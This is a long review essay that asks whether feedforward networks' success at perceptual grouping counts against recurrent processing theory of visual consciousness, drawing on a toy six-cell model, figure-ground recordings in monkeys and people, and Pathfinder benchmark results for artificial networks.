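# Does feedforward success at perceptual grouping count against recurrent processing theory?

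## Recurrent processing theory, perceptual grouping and the question between them

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is a theory of visual consciousness that the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, of the University of Amsterdam, has developed since about 2000. It divides the brain's response to an image into two phases. First, signals pass once through the visual areas, from those that detect simple features up to those that recognise objects. Then signals also travel back to earlier areas, and the areas begin to influence one another. According to RPT, conscious seeing begins only with the second phase.

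Much of the evidence for the theory comes from perceptual grouping, in which the visual system combines separate image elements into contours, surfaces or objects. Examples include telling a figure from its background and following one line through a tangle of others. Lamme and other neuroscientists thought that tasks like these depended on the second phase. Researchers have since trained artificial networks without loops to do some of these tasks well. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025) describes one that detects contours much as people do. Some conclude that this counts against RPT. Others reply that the theory is about experience, so a network's skill at grouping is irrelevant to it.

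### Experience and report

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) say in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the main scientific theories, that a system has a conscious experience when there is "something it is like" for the system to have it. Reading a page involves a visual experience, whereas the brain regulates hormones without any conscious experience, even though this takes sophisticated information processing. Some visual processing is also unconscious. In a masking experiment, a picture flashes up and a second picture, the mask, follows almost at once. People don't experience the first picture, but it can still speed up their response to something similar a moment later.

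Phenomenal consciousness differs in meaning from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information being available for reasoning, controlling action and report. The two usually occur together, but whether one can occur without the other is an open question. It is hard to test because report is the standard evidence that someone has experienced something.

Split-brain patients show how hard it can be to tell from behaviour whether someone has seen something. Surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the two halves of these patients' brains. When an object appears on the left, the patient denies seeing it, because the right hemisphere receives the image and cannot speak, but the left hand can often draw the object. Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, argues that behaviour alone will never settle such cases, because every behavioural measure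 also involves some further capacity, such as language, attention or memory. Lamme proposes giving neural evidence the same standing as behavioural evidence. Researchers would begin with clear cases, such as a plainly visible picture and a deeply masked one, find the neural ingredient that separates them, and use it to decide the unclear ones. A theory built in this way can attribute experience to people who deny having it, and much of the later argument about testing RPT stems from this feature.

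### The sweep, the loops and two kinds of grouping

According to Lamme, each level of visual cortex needs only about 10 milliseconds to process a new image, so signals reach the whole brain, including areas that prepare movements, within 100 to 150 milliseconds. This first pass is called the feedforward sweep. Even during this sweep, neurons respond selectively to motion, depth, colour and shape from their first impulses, and some respond selectively to faces.

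Recurrent processing follows, through two kinds of connection. Horizontal connections join neurons within the same area, and feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones. Either kind can carry a neuron's output back to it via other neurons.

Artificial networks are also described as feedforward or recurrent. In a feedforward network, signals pass from input to output once, and no unit's output returns to influence that unit. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's later activity depends on its own earlier output. The visual cortex is always a recurrent network, so its feedforward sweep is the period before its loops have had much effect, whereas an artificial feedforward network has no loops at all.

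Grouping also comes in two forms, which Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, illustrates with a picture of a zebra and a giraffe. Base grouping relies on the many neurons in visual cortex that are each wired to respond to a fixed combination of features. One might respond only to lines that are both red and vertical, and another, in a higher area, to the combination of head, legs, trunk and stripes that makes up a zebra. The feedforward sweep is enough to activate these neurons. But no neuron is tuned to this particular zebra in this particular pose. Working out which of the many contours in the picture belong to it takes incremental grouping, which combines information from many separate neurons step by step. The brain cannot avoid incremental grouping by adding more neurons tuned to fixed combinations, because the possible combinations of features far outnumber the neurons,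 a problem neuroscientists call the combinatorial explosion.

Curve tracing is the standard laboratory case of incremental grouping. A person sees two or more winding curves and has to say whether two marks lie on the same one. Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) recount in *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* that the time people take grows in proportion to the length of curve they have to trace. Recordings from visual cortex show a matching delay. Neurons that respond to points on the relevant curve raise their firing rate later the farther along the curve their point lies, as if a label were spreading from one end to the other. This extra firing is absent from the first response to the image.

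According to recurrent processing theory, a visual representation becomes conscious when recurrent activity, and not only the feedforward sweep, processes it. The sweep extracts features, assigns categories and carries out base grouping, all without experience. Recurrent activity among the visual areas then organises the features into a scene, which the person sees. People need attention, memory and the frontal and parietal areas that support them to report what they see, but not to see it. For global workspace theory, one of the main rivals, the condition for experience is wide broadcast across the brain. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) say cautiously that the sweep is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness". The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch, in *A new low*, gives a firmer version of the theory, on which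 recurrent loops within visual cortex are necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness if certain background conditions hold. Those conditions matter because, as Butlin and colleagues note, it is doubtful that visual tissue kept active in a dish would have experiences.

### A row of six cells

A very small task makes it easier to see what does and does not follow from feedforward success. There are six cells in a row, each filled or empty, and the task is to determine whether an unbroken run of filled cells joins cell 1 to cell 6. This is a very simple form of curve tracing, and at least three different devices can do it.

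Version (a) is a loop of six units, one for each cell. At the start, unit 1 has a label if cell 1 is filled, and no other unit has one. Five steps follow. At each step, a unit whose cell is filled keeps its label if it has one, or takes one from a neighbour that had a label at the step before. A unit whose cell is empty never has a label. Write xᵢ for "cell i is filled" and Lᵢ(t) for "unit i has a label after step t". The rule is then

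Lᵢ(t) = xᵢ and [Lᵢ₋₁(t−1) or Lᵢ(t−1) or Lᵢ₊₁(t−1)],

where a neighbour beyond the end of the row counts as unlabelled. The answer is yes if unit 6 has a label after step 5. The model that Mollard and colleagues built of curve tracing in the brain works on a similar principle, though with several spatial scales and with connections it has to learn. Enhanced activity spreads between neighbouring units, and a separate set of units, driven by the image alone, blocks the spread wherever there is no curve. In the row of cells, the condition "xᵢ and" does the blocking.

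Version (b) has five layers of six units. The first layer applies the rule to the starting labels, the second applies the same rule to the first layer's result, and so on up to the fifth. Every layer also receives the pattern of filled and empty cells. Signals only move upwards, so this is a feedforward network. Replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs is called unfolding, and critics of RPT have based a separate argument on it.

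Version (c) is a single unit that receives a wire from each of the six cells and fires only if all six are filled. It is a base grouping in Roelfsema's sense, a conjunction fixed by the wiring.

There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill the row, and the three versions agree on every one. In version (a) a label can start only at cell 1 and can move only one cell per step, and it can never enter an empty cell. After t steps, then, unit i has a label exactly when cells 1 to i are all filled and i is no greater than t + 1. Put i = 6 and t = 5, and unit 6 has a label exactly when all six cells are filled, which is also the condition under which (c) fires. Version (b) matches (a) because the labels in its first layer are those of (a) after step 1, the labels in its second layer are those after step 2, and so on. Sorting the 64 patterns by their first empty cell gives the whole picture:

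| First empty cell | Number of patterns | Labels at the end of (a), and in the last layer of (b) | Unit in (c) | Answer of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | none | silent | no |
| 2 | 16 | cell 1 | silent | no |
| 3 | 8 | cells 1–2 | silent | no |
| 4 | 4 | cells 1–3 | silent | no |
| 5 | 2 | cells 1–4 | silent | no |
| 6 | 1 | cells 1–5 | silent | no |
| no empty cell | 1 | cells 1–6 | fires | yes |

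The three versions have much less in common internally. Version (a) uses six units five times each, (b) uses thirty units once each, and (c) uses one unit once. Unlike (c), the first two also produce a map of which cells belong together with cell 1. Version (a) has what Butlin and colleagues call implementational recurrence, physical loops in which the same units process information repeatedly. Version (b) has only what they call algorithmic recurrence, the repetition of one operation, here across successive layers, and (c) has neither kind.

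The versions also grow at very different rates. Suppose the task is to find a path of filled squares between opposite corners of a 20-by-20 grid. A device like (c) would need a unit for every possible path, and the shortest paths alone number about 35 billion. A loop like (a), with the same rule extended to neighbours above and below, needs 400 units and at most 399 steps. Unfolding that loop, as in (b), takes at most 399 layers of 400 units, or 159,600 units in all. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a reason not to hard-wire every grouping, but by itself it is no reason to think that grouping needs loops, since the unfolded version avoids it without them.

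The example is useful because the task stays fixed while the wiring changes. Nobody supposes that six units in a row see anything, with or without a loop.

### Three claims that run together

Discussions of RPT and grouping tend to mix three claims:

1. Experience is recurrent activity.
2. Grouping requires recurrence.
3. Grouping signals in the brain are evidence of recurrence, and so of experience.

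The first is a claim about what experience is. Lamme (2006) comes close to making it true by definition: "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing". The paper's reasons have little to do with grouping, and a person could accept them without having any view on how contours are grouped. One is that masked pictures can activate neurons even in frontal and parietal areas without anyone seeing them, which suggests that neural activation alone is not enough for experience, wherever it occurs. Another is that recurrence makes connected neurons active at the same time, which is the condition for synapses to change and the brain to learn.

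Claim 2 is about what it takes to perform a task. Researchers have usually hedged it. Lamme and Roelfsema wrote that recurrent processing is necessary "in many cases" before the brain attentively groups an object's features, and *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (2016) describes computing connectedness in a purely feedforward way as difficult, not impossible. The claim is also ambiguous, because it could be about primate brains, given the neurons and time they have, or about any system.

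Claim 3 is about how to interpret recordings. In monkeys, neurons in early visual cortex give a stronger late response to a patch of texture when it belongs to a figure than when it belongs to the background. This is called figure-ground modulation. Lamme takes it as a sign of recurrent activity and then, through claim 1, as a sign of experience, possibly even in an animal or person who reports no figure. These two inferences need separate support.

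A feedforward solver directly contradicts only claim 2, and only when that claim is about every possible system. Versions (b) and (c) do the grouping without a loop, so it is false that all grouping requires one. Claim 1 implies nothing about which tasks a system without loops can perform. On claim 3, a late signal in a monkey's cortex may well come from recurrence there, even if a computer can do the grouping without it. A feedforward solver could weaken claim 3 only indirectly, by removing a premise from the argument that the brain is grouping, grouping needs loops, and so loops must be at work. Anyone who relied on that argument would need physiological evidence instead, such as the delay before the signal appears.

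In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, however, Lamme (2020) brings claim 1 much closer to claim 2. He describes perceptual organisation, which includes grouping and figure-ground segregation, as the function central to the transition from unconscious to conscious vision.

### The argument that the theory is untouched

The view that feedforward solvers leave RPT where it was takes claim 1 as the theory's core. Step by step, the argument is this:

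1. According to RPT, a visual representation is conscious if and only if recurrent activity processes it, given suitable background conditions.
2. Two kinds of finding could therefore contradict RPT: recurrent activity under those conditions without experience, or visual experience without recurrent activity.
3. A feedforward solver has no recurrent activity, so it cannot be a finding of the first kind.
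4. It is a finding of the second kind only if it has visual experience.
5. Its correct answers on a grouping task do not show that it has visual experience, because RPT ties experience to recurrent activity and not to grouping ability.
6. So the success of feedforward solvers at grouping does not contradict RPT.

Someone can accept both the argument and every line of the table above. The first and third premises depend on choices of wording. The first is closer to Lamme's 2006 position than to his 2020 position, and the third assumes that the repeated layers in version (b) do not count as recurrence.

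The objection is that if a system without loops can do all the same visual work, recurrence makes no difference to what the system can do. The theory would then be untestable, because the only evidence left that experience is present would be recurrent processing itself, a criticism that *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) makes of Lamme's model.

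## Experiments on figures that are seen or missed

Whether RPT leaves recurrence as the only evidence of experience depends on what else comes and goes with experience. Since the 1990s, Lamme and others have recorded brain activity in monkeys and people as they see or miss a figure, to find out which part of the activity differs between the two cases. Most of these experiments use the same kind of picture.

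### A square made of lines

The screen is covered in short parallel lines, except in one square region where the lines slant the other way. The square is no brighter than its surroundings and has no outline, so viewers can find it only by grouping the lines of one slant and separating them from the rest.

Lamme showed pictures like this to monkeys while recording from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each V1 neuron responds directly to only a small part of the scene, its receptive field, which is typically about one degree across, or roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The receptive field lay inside the square on some trials and on the background on others. The lines inside the receptive field were identical in both cases, and only the surroundings differed. The neurons fired identically for about the first 100 milliseconds,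 then fired more when the lines belonged to the square. Lamme takes this difference, called figure-ground modulation, as a sign of recurrent activity.

According to *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995), the extra firing occurred only when a neuron's receptive field was within the figure. There was none just outside the boundary, where the change of slant was equally close. This suggests that a nearby change of slant is not enough to cause the extra firing.

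*Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex* (1996), by Zipser and colleagues, extended the result to figures that differed from their background in colour, brightness or depth. In four macaques the modulation began 80 to 100 ms after the picture appeared, and texture up to four or five degrees from the centre of the receptive field could contribute to it. In the versions using depth, the same patch of lines could look like part of a square floating in front of a background or like background showing through a frame, and the neurons fired more when it looked like part of the square. In another version each eye saw a square, but the lines in the two eyes' images slanted in opposite directions. The images fused into a uniform field of crosses with no visible square, and the modulation was absent.

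Laboratories have disagreed about whether the effect exists. Arall, Romeo and Supèr (2012), in *Role of Feedforward and Feedback Projections in Figure-Ground Responses*, recount that recordings published by Rossi and colleagues in 2001 implied that macaque visual cortex has no such modulation. Supèr and a co-author replied that Rossi's group may have underestimated it. A more recent experiment, *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, supports the original finding of modulation. The researchers recorded from 111 sites in V1 and 75 in V4, a higher visual area, in three monkeys, and excluded any V1 site whose receptive field touched an edge between regions. Figures still produced more activity than backgrounds, even though the monkeys were judging contrast and the figures were irrelevant to their task.

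### When the late signal disappears

In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), Lamme and colleagues made the bluntest comparison, recording from V1 while monkeys were awake and looking at the screen, and again under anaesthesia. The figures differed from their backgrounds in the slant or motion of their elements. Under anaesthesia, the neurons still responded selectively to slant and direction of motion, but they no longer fired more for the figure than for the background.

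Anaesthesia changes much besides experience, and some effects of context survive it. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* lists several recorded in anaesthetised animals. Most of these seem to reach barely beyond a neuron's own receptive field, whereas the signal for a whole figure has to span several degrees. The choice of drug may also matter. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* describes weak figure-ground modulation in V4, starting at 79 ms, in monkeys given fentanyl. Fentanyl relieves pain without causing loss of consciousness, whereas the isoflurane used in 1998 does cause it. The difference fits Lamme's account, but the two experiments also recorded from different areas.

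Masking can hide a figure from an awake animal. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), macaques had to find a textured square and move their eyes to it. After a variable interval, a mask of randomly scattered textured squares replaced the picture. When the mask appeared no more than about 50 ms after the target, the monkeys did no better than chance. At longer intervals, their performance rose quickly to its ceiling. Figure-ground modulation was likewise absent at intervals up to 50 ms and increased beyond that. Even at the short intervals, V1 neurons responded vigorously to the target, and their responses differed with orientation.

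The timing suggests why 50 ms is enough. V1 neurons begin to respond roughly 30 to 60 ms after an image appears, so a mask shown 50 ms after the target reaches V1 at about 80 to 110 ms, just as the figure signal would be starting. Lamme and colleagues conclude that the mask interrupts the exchange between V1 and higher areas. But a mask also cuts short the input from the eyes, so the signal's disappearance doesn't by itself establish which route the signal takes.

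In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001), Supèr and colleagues compared seen and missed figures without using a drug or a mask. They trained monkeys to look towards a textured square if there was one and to keep their eyes still if there wasn't. A fifth of the trials had no square, and the monkeys kept still on about 8% of the rest. On these misses, the figure-ground modulation was absent, although the first burst of firing was as strong as when the monkeys found the square.

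This comes closest to the comparison RPT needs, because the kind of picture stays the same and only the monkey's response differs. A monkey that keeps still, though, may have seen the square and failed to act. The researchers place the late activity between purely sensory processing and the stages of decision and movement, but Arall and colleagues connect figure-ground modulation with working memory and with preparing an eye movement. If the modulation partly reflects memory or readiness to move, a lapse in either could reduce it on trials where the monkey did see the square. The recordings with irrelevant figures are evidence against explaining all of the modulation this way, because those monkeys had no reason to remember the figure or look at it.

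### Masked squares in people

The masking result also holds in people, as far as scalp recordings can show. *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007), by Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme, used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity from outside the head. According to the summary in *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion*, the mask disrupted later activity in early visual areas but left earlier activity in higher areas intact. One would expect this order if the feedforward sweep reached the higher areas and the mask then prevented signals from returning.

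A second experiment used the fact that masks work better on some people than on others. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing leading up to visual perception*, showed 19 students a texture for 100 ms, then a mask for 17 to 50 ms, and asked whether there had been a square. For each student, they subtracted the average EEG for textures without a square from the average for textures with one. The two sets contained the same lines overall, so the difference reflected the square rather than the lines that made it up. They then looked for moments when this difference was related to how well a student detected squares.

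At 121 ms the remainder was measurable but unrelated to detection. At 160 ms it was related to detection, and this activity came from farther back in the head, probably from early visual areas. Parietal and frontal activity followed within 200 ms and was also related to detection, so a supporter of global workspace theory could accept all of these findings.

The activity at 121 ms matters to the dispute about feedforward networks because it already differed between textures with and without a square, and Fahrenfort and colleagues attribute it to the feedforward sweep. If they are right, the human brain registers something about the figure on the first pass, and a person can still fail to see it. RPT can easily accept this, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that every kind of grouping requires recurrence.

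### Grouping and recurrence without reported sight

In the experiments so far, the late signal, the grouping of the figure and the report of seeing it are mostly present or absent together. To find out which of them matters for experience, researchers need cases in which some of them occur without the others.

Fahrenfort and other researchers produced one such case in 2012 with faces. Each eye saw a face that differed from its background only in the slant of the lines. In one condition, the two eyes' images had opposing slants, so the face vanished when the images fused. In another, the face stayed visible. The fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, distinguished faces from other pictures equally well in both conditions. Classifiers, programs that learn to tell patterns of brain activity apart, could detect the invisible faces after training on visible ones. Unlike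 the invisible faces, the visible ones produced strong interactions between the face area and earlier visual areas, more synchronous activity and figure-ground modulation.

Lamme treats this as further evidence that the brain can categorise a face the person doesn't see. The result also bears on grouping, because only the lines set each face apart, so a brain that responds to the face must have extracted some of its shape from them. It apparently did so without the strong recurrent interactions that accompanied visible faces. Weak or brief recurrence could have escaped the measurements, but this appears to be a limited feedforward success at grouping in the human brain.

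Experiments with illusory figures separate recurrence from report in a different way. In a Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out of them face one another so that the cut edges line up. People see a bright triangle on top of three whole discs, although most of its outline isn't there. In 2017 Fahrenfort and colleagues compared two ways of making people miss such figures, masking and the attentional blink. In the attentional blink, a person who has just picked out one target in a rapid stream of pictures often misses a second target that follows soon after. According to *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, masking disrupted the brain activity associated with integrating the illusory figure, but the attentional blink left it in place.

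The comparison was flawed because masking had reduced people's performance almost to chance, while the attentional blink had reduced it much less. The difference in brain activity might therefore only have reflected a difference in difficulty. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with 30 participants, adjusting the contrast of the mask until performance was equally poor in the two conditions. How well participants' confidence matched the accuracy of their answers was also equal. The pictures also contained a second kind of triangle, with real line segments that lined up but no illusion, so the researchers could separate the alignment of edges from the illusion. Classifiers trained on EEG recordings gave the following results.

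| Time after the picture | What the classifiers detected | Effect of masking | Effect of the attentional blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–95 ms | local contrast | slight reduction | no clear effect |
| 140–190 ms | alignment of edges | larger reduction | smaller reduction |
| 200–250 ms | activity specific to the illusion | none left | no clear effect |
| 375–475 ms | presence of the illusory triangle | reduction | about the same reduction |

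The activity at 200 to 250 ms came mainly from the back of the head, and the researchers take it as a marker of recurrence within visual cortex. On that reading, this recurrence continues during the attentional blink even though people often fail to report the triangle. According to RPT, they may have experienced the triangle without being able to access the experience. According to global workspace theory, the triangle stayed unconscious, because only the activity after 375 ms reflects the wide broadcast that experience requires, and that activity varied with people's answers. The experiment doesn't settle which theory is right, because people performed above chance in both conditions, so some of them presumably saw the triangle on some trials, and because late activity can also reflect deciding and reporting.

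When the figures were masked, people judged whether the illusory triangle was there as accurately as they did during the attentional blink, but EEG no longer showed the activity specific to the illusion. They may have relied on the aligned edges, which were a good enough cue, or on activity too weak for EEG to detect. Either way, people performed equally well on a grouping task with very different activity in visual cortex, so the two conditions could not be told apart from their answers alone.

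Claims that people group figures they cannot see are less secure. The usual method is interocular suppression, in which one eye is shown a striking image, often a rapidly changing pattern, so that the viewer stops seeing what is in front of the other eye. Lamme's review finds that results for Kanizsa figures conflict directly. Harris and colleagues reported in 2011 that the illusion doesn't persist under suppression, and Wang and colleagues reported in 2012 that it does. Part of the problem is deciding what counts as invisible. People often say that they saw nothing but still guess better than chance, and Lamme points out that experiments seldom bring their performance down to chance. Some people who appear to group figures without seeing them may therefore be seeing them faintly.

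People with blindsight have damage to V1 and report no vision in part of the visual field, but can respond to some of what appears there. Some of them report seeing a Kanizsa figure when one of its discs falls in the blind part, so the disc contributes to the figure they see even though they don't see the disc itself.

Even a firm demonstration of unconscious grouping would count against RPT only if recordings revealed recurrence of the kind that normally goes with seeing.

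### Seeing without grouping

People with visual form agnosia present the reverse problem. After brain damage, they have trouble with even basic aspects of shape, and may be unable to tell a square from an oblong or trace where one object ends and the next begins. They may still report seeing colours, textures and light, and nobody considers them blind in the ordinary sense.

As far as these patients can describe it, their experience continues without much of the organisation that most people's has. This is a difficulty for the view that visual experience requires a scene divided into figures and background, which Lamme comes close to holding when he places perceptual organisation at the transition to conscious vision. It is less of a difficulty for the claim that experience is recurrent activity, because recurrence may continue in the parts of visual cortex that survive. Testing this prediction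 would require recordings from these patients like those from the monkeys.

Grouping can also fail partially. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences*, Brooks, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2012) tested LG, who has had agnosia since childhood. LG's brain shows no visible damage, but its intermediate visual areas function abnormally. LG could still use local cues to decide which side of an edge was the figure, but the wider surroundings didn't influence the decision normally. This resembles the division Lamme's group found in V1, where some figure-ground signals depend on higher areas much more than others do. So it is too coarse to say that such patients cannot group. Some of the grouping they retain may be enough for the kind of seeing they report.

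### The objection that recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient

In a short reply to Lamme, *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), Naotsugu Tsuchiya and a co-author accept his general framework but doubt that he has matched experience to the right neural mechanism. They give one reason to think that experience can occur without recurrence and another to think that recurrence can occur without experience.

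The first reason concerns the gist of a scene. People who glimpse a photograph can often say that it showed a beach or a street, even if they can report few details. The reply suggests that the feedforward sweep alone may be enough to extract this gist, and that people are conscious of it. If both are true, recurrence is not necessary for experience.

This is hard to test because in a normal brain recurrence follows the feedforward sweep within a fraction of a second. The brain might classify a scene as a beach during the sweep, but the person might not experience a beach until recurrence begins. A fast answer therefore wouldn't show whether the experience began before recurrence. A convincing counterexample would be someone who reports a clear experience of the scene's gist while recordings show no recurrent activity related to the scene. Masking studies come closest to removing recurrence,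 and people in them mostly report seeing nothing.

The second reason, which is potentially more damaging, comes from recordings made during perceptual suppression, in which a viewer stops seeing an image that is still in front of the eye. According to the reply, these recordings contain recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that the viewer does not consciously see. RPT's defenders can say that people in the attentional blink saw the second target but failed to access it. That answer is less plausible for suppression because, as Lamme himself points out, someone who misses a target through inattention can see it by attending to it, whereas someone whose view of it is suppressed can do nothing to bring it back.

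Later recordings have made suppression harder for either side to use as evidence. When a picture shown to one eye suppresses a picture shown to the other, some neurons in early visual areas respond less to the suppressed picture, and researchers at first linked this change directly to conscious perception. But Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, found a small change of this kind in macaque V1 whether the monkeys were awake or anaesthetised. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports the same pattern in mice, with a competing picture in the other eye strongly reducing the responses of 127 visual cortex cells in five anaesthetised animals.

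These experiments concern competition between the eyes, not grouping, and they don't establish that the competition involves feedback from higher areas. But they do make it risky to infer experience from V1 activity just because that activity follows what an awake animal sees. Unlike suppression between the eyes, figure-ground modulation passed the test of disappearing under anaesthesia. RPT can now answer the second reason only by specifying which recurrence matters, for instance by its strength, its extent or the areas it connects. Otherwise, the theory's defenders could dismiss each awkward case as the wrong kind of recurrence.

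### From grouping to recurrence

Since artificial networks can find figures without loops, a monkey's success with the textured square doesn't by itself show that its brain used recurrence. Recordings from V1 also suggest that recurrence isn't always needed, at least for borders. Papale et al. (2024), in *V1 neurons are tuned to perceptual borders in natural scenes*, compared borders that matter for perceiving a scene with irrelevant ones of the same contrast. V1 neurons responded more strongly to the relevant borders after only about 50 ms. The researchers attribute this early difference to the feedforward response. Context later strengthened the responses to relevant borders.

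However, the case for recurrence in the textured-square experiments has other support, because researchers have looked directly for the source of the late signal. To separate the signal's timing from the first burst of firing, Zipser and colleagues began with a uniform texture, waited for the neurons to settle, and then changed only the part of the picture outside the receptive field, so that a square appeared around it. The neurons still fired more 80 to 100 ms later. The delay therefore belongs to the figure signal and isn't left over from the neurons' initial response.

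A signal's delay still doesn't show which route it took. Feedback fibres carry signals at about 3.5 metres per second, as fast as feedforward ones, so a trip of 35 millimetres takes only 10 ms. Horizontal fibres within V1 are about ten times slower, and a signal travelling through them would take about 86 ms to cross 30 millimetres of cortex. A late signal might therefore arrive by horizontal connections, by feedback after further processing in higher areas, or by both. Feedback can also act early, since cooling the motion area MT changed figure-ground signals in the early part of the V1 response. Treating everything before 100 ms as feedforward and everything after it as recurrent is therefore only a rough rule, including for the early border signals.

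Lesions provide stronger evidence. Lamme, Supèr and their colleagues removed much of the belt of visual cortex surrounding V1 and V2, including parts of V3, V4 and MT, and recorded from V1 before and after. In the intact brain, the extra firing began at the edge of the square and then appeared across its interior, which Lamme describes as filling-in. After the lesion, the edge signal remained but the interior signal was gone. V1 comes before the missing areas on the feedforward route, so losing them could change its firing in this way only if they normally sent signals back to it. Those areas get most of their visual input through V1, so the returning signals complete a loop. General damage to V1 is an unlikely explanation, since the edge signal survived.

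Arall and colleagues don't dispute the loss of the extra firing, but they do dispute how the firing was described. They note that it starts at the same moment across the whole interior, which suggests separate mechanisms for edges and surfaces rather than a signal spreading inwards. *Altered figure-ground perception in monkeys with an extra-striate lesion* (2007) reports that the lesion also harmed the monkeys' perception of figures. This finding is weaker evidence about feedback, because the animals had lost the higher areas themselves as well as the signals those areas send back.

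Researchers can't make such lesions in healthy people, but a magnetic pulse through the skull can briefly disrupt a patch of cortex. *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure-ground segregation*, by Wokke and colleagues, reports an experiment that applied such pulses to V1 and V2 at different moments, using pictures that separated detecting a figure's border from segregating its surface. The pulses interfered during two periods, one 96 to 119 ms after the picture appeared and one later. If early visual cortex only passed signals upwards, it should have finished its part by the second period.

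Recordings from different depths of the cortex offer a further test, because feedforward and feedback connections end in different layers. In V1, which has six layers, feedforward input arrives mainly in layer 4, near the middle, while feedback from higher areas ends above and below it. In monkeys, the extra firing for a figure is strongest in the upper and lower layers and weaker in layer 4, as expected if it came from feedback, with some contribution from horizontal connections.

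*Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* reports both tests of whether mice perceive figures and recordings from their V1. A mouse's success on the tests is weak evidence of loops in its visual cortex, and the recordings are stronger evidence. When the researchers covered a neuron's receptive field with a blank grey region and showed stripes only outside the field, many V1 neurons still responded. The response was late, like figure-ground modulation, and the recordings suggested that its input arrived in layer 5, whereas an ordinary feedforward response begins in layer 4.

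## Artificial networks that find contours and trace paths without recurrence

Recordings from V1 suggest that monkeys use recurrent connections to find figures, but they can't show that every system must. The usual reason for thinking recurrence necessary was the combinatorial explosion. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* recounts that earlier work assumed contours can take too many shapes for a feedforward system to detect, and that neurons probably have to link neighbouring elements through feedback or lateral (horizontal) connections.

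Researchers can test this argument with artificial networks. Most of the networks in these tests are convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters across the picture, or across the previous layer's output, so the network can detect a pattern anywhere once it has learned to detect it in one place. A unit's receptive field, like a neuron's, is the part of the picture that can affect it, and receptive fields usually grow from layer to layer. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training sends error signals backwards through the layers, but a trained feedforward network processes each picture in a single forward pass.

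### Pathfinder

*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task called Pathfinder, which asks whether two marked points lie on the same curved path. The paths are dashed lines of short white bars. Every picture has 150 bars, which form two long paths and many shorter distractors. White circles mark either both ends of one long path or one end of each long path. A network can't find the answer by looking for a loose end, because both kinds of picture have the same paths. The distance between the circles isn't a reliable clue either, because the two long paths always start near each other. The long paths have 6, 9 or 14 bars, depending on the version, and each version has a million pictures.

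Linsley's group expected recurrence to help, and built a small recurrent circuit based on a model of visual cortex. It has a single layer of horizontal connections, through which nearby units repeatedly excite and inhibit one another. With eight rounds of these interactions, the circuit was almost perfect at every path length. It needed at least four rounds for 6 bars, six for 9 and eight for 14, much as people take longer to trace longer curves. But recurrence alone wasn't enough, since a standard recurrent layer did worse, and even a two-layer version could not solve the 9-bar or 14-bar task.

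The researchers compared this circuit with 15 small feedforward networks, which had between one and ten times as many parameters. Those with one layer did no better than chance on 9 or 14 bars. Adding layers helped, but only the five-layer network with the largest filters came close to solving the 14-bar version. Much larger feedforward networks did solve it. One was the deepest of three residual networks (ResNets), which are designed to recognise objects, and the others were designed to label every pixel in a picture.

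Kim, Linsley and colleagues repeated the task with far fewer pictures to see which networks could learn it from limited data (*Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping*, 2019). The table gives the results for the longest paths. The number after "ResNet" is the number of layers, and parameters are given as multiples of the 2018 recurrent circuit's parameter count.

| Network | Parameters | 900,000 training pictures (2018) | 54,000 training pictures (2019) |
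|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, horizontal connections | 1 (2018 circuit) | solved | solved, by a related circuit |
| ResNet-18 | not given | not solved | not solved |
| ResNet-50 | not given | not solved | solved |
| ResNet-152 | nearly 1,000 | solved | solved |
| Fully convolutional network | 200 | solved | not tested |
| U-Net | over 350 | solved | not solved |
| SegNet | 400 | solved | not tested |

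ResNet-50 and U-Net reversed their ranking between the two experiments. U-Net did worse with less data, as expected, but ResNet-50 did better, most likely because of changes in the training procedure. In 2018 the researchers trained each ResNet with one learning rate for four passes through the images. In 2019 they tried four learning rates, trained for up to 48 passes and kept the best of 20 runs. A network's failure at Pathfinder may therefore be due to its training rather than its lack of recurrence, so the successes are more informative than the failures.

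Kim's group also tested whether networks could tell if two marks lay on the same letter or on different letters in images of overlapping, distorted letters. ResNet-18 and U-Net succeeded and the deeper ResNets failed, although ResNet-50 succeeded when trained on four times as many images. A recurrent network with both horizontal and top-down connections learned both tasks from the smaller training sets, with at most about a tenth as many parameters as the large feedforward networks. Defenders of recurrence can appeal to this efficiency, but some feedforward networks still solved the tasks.

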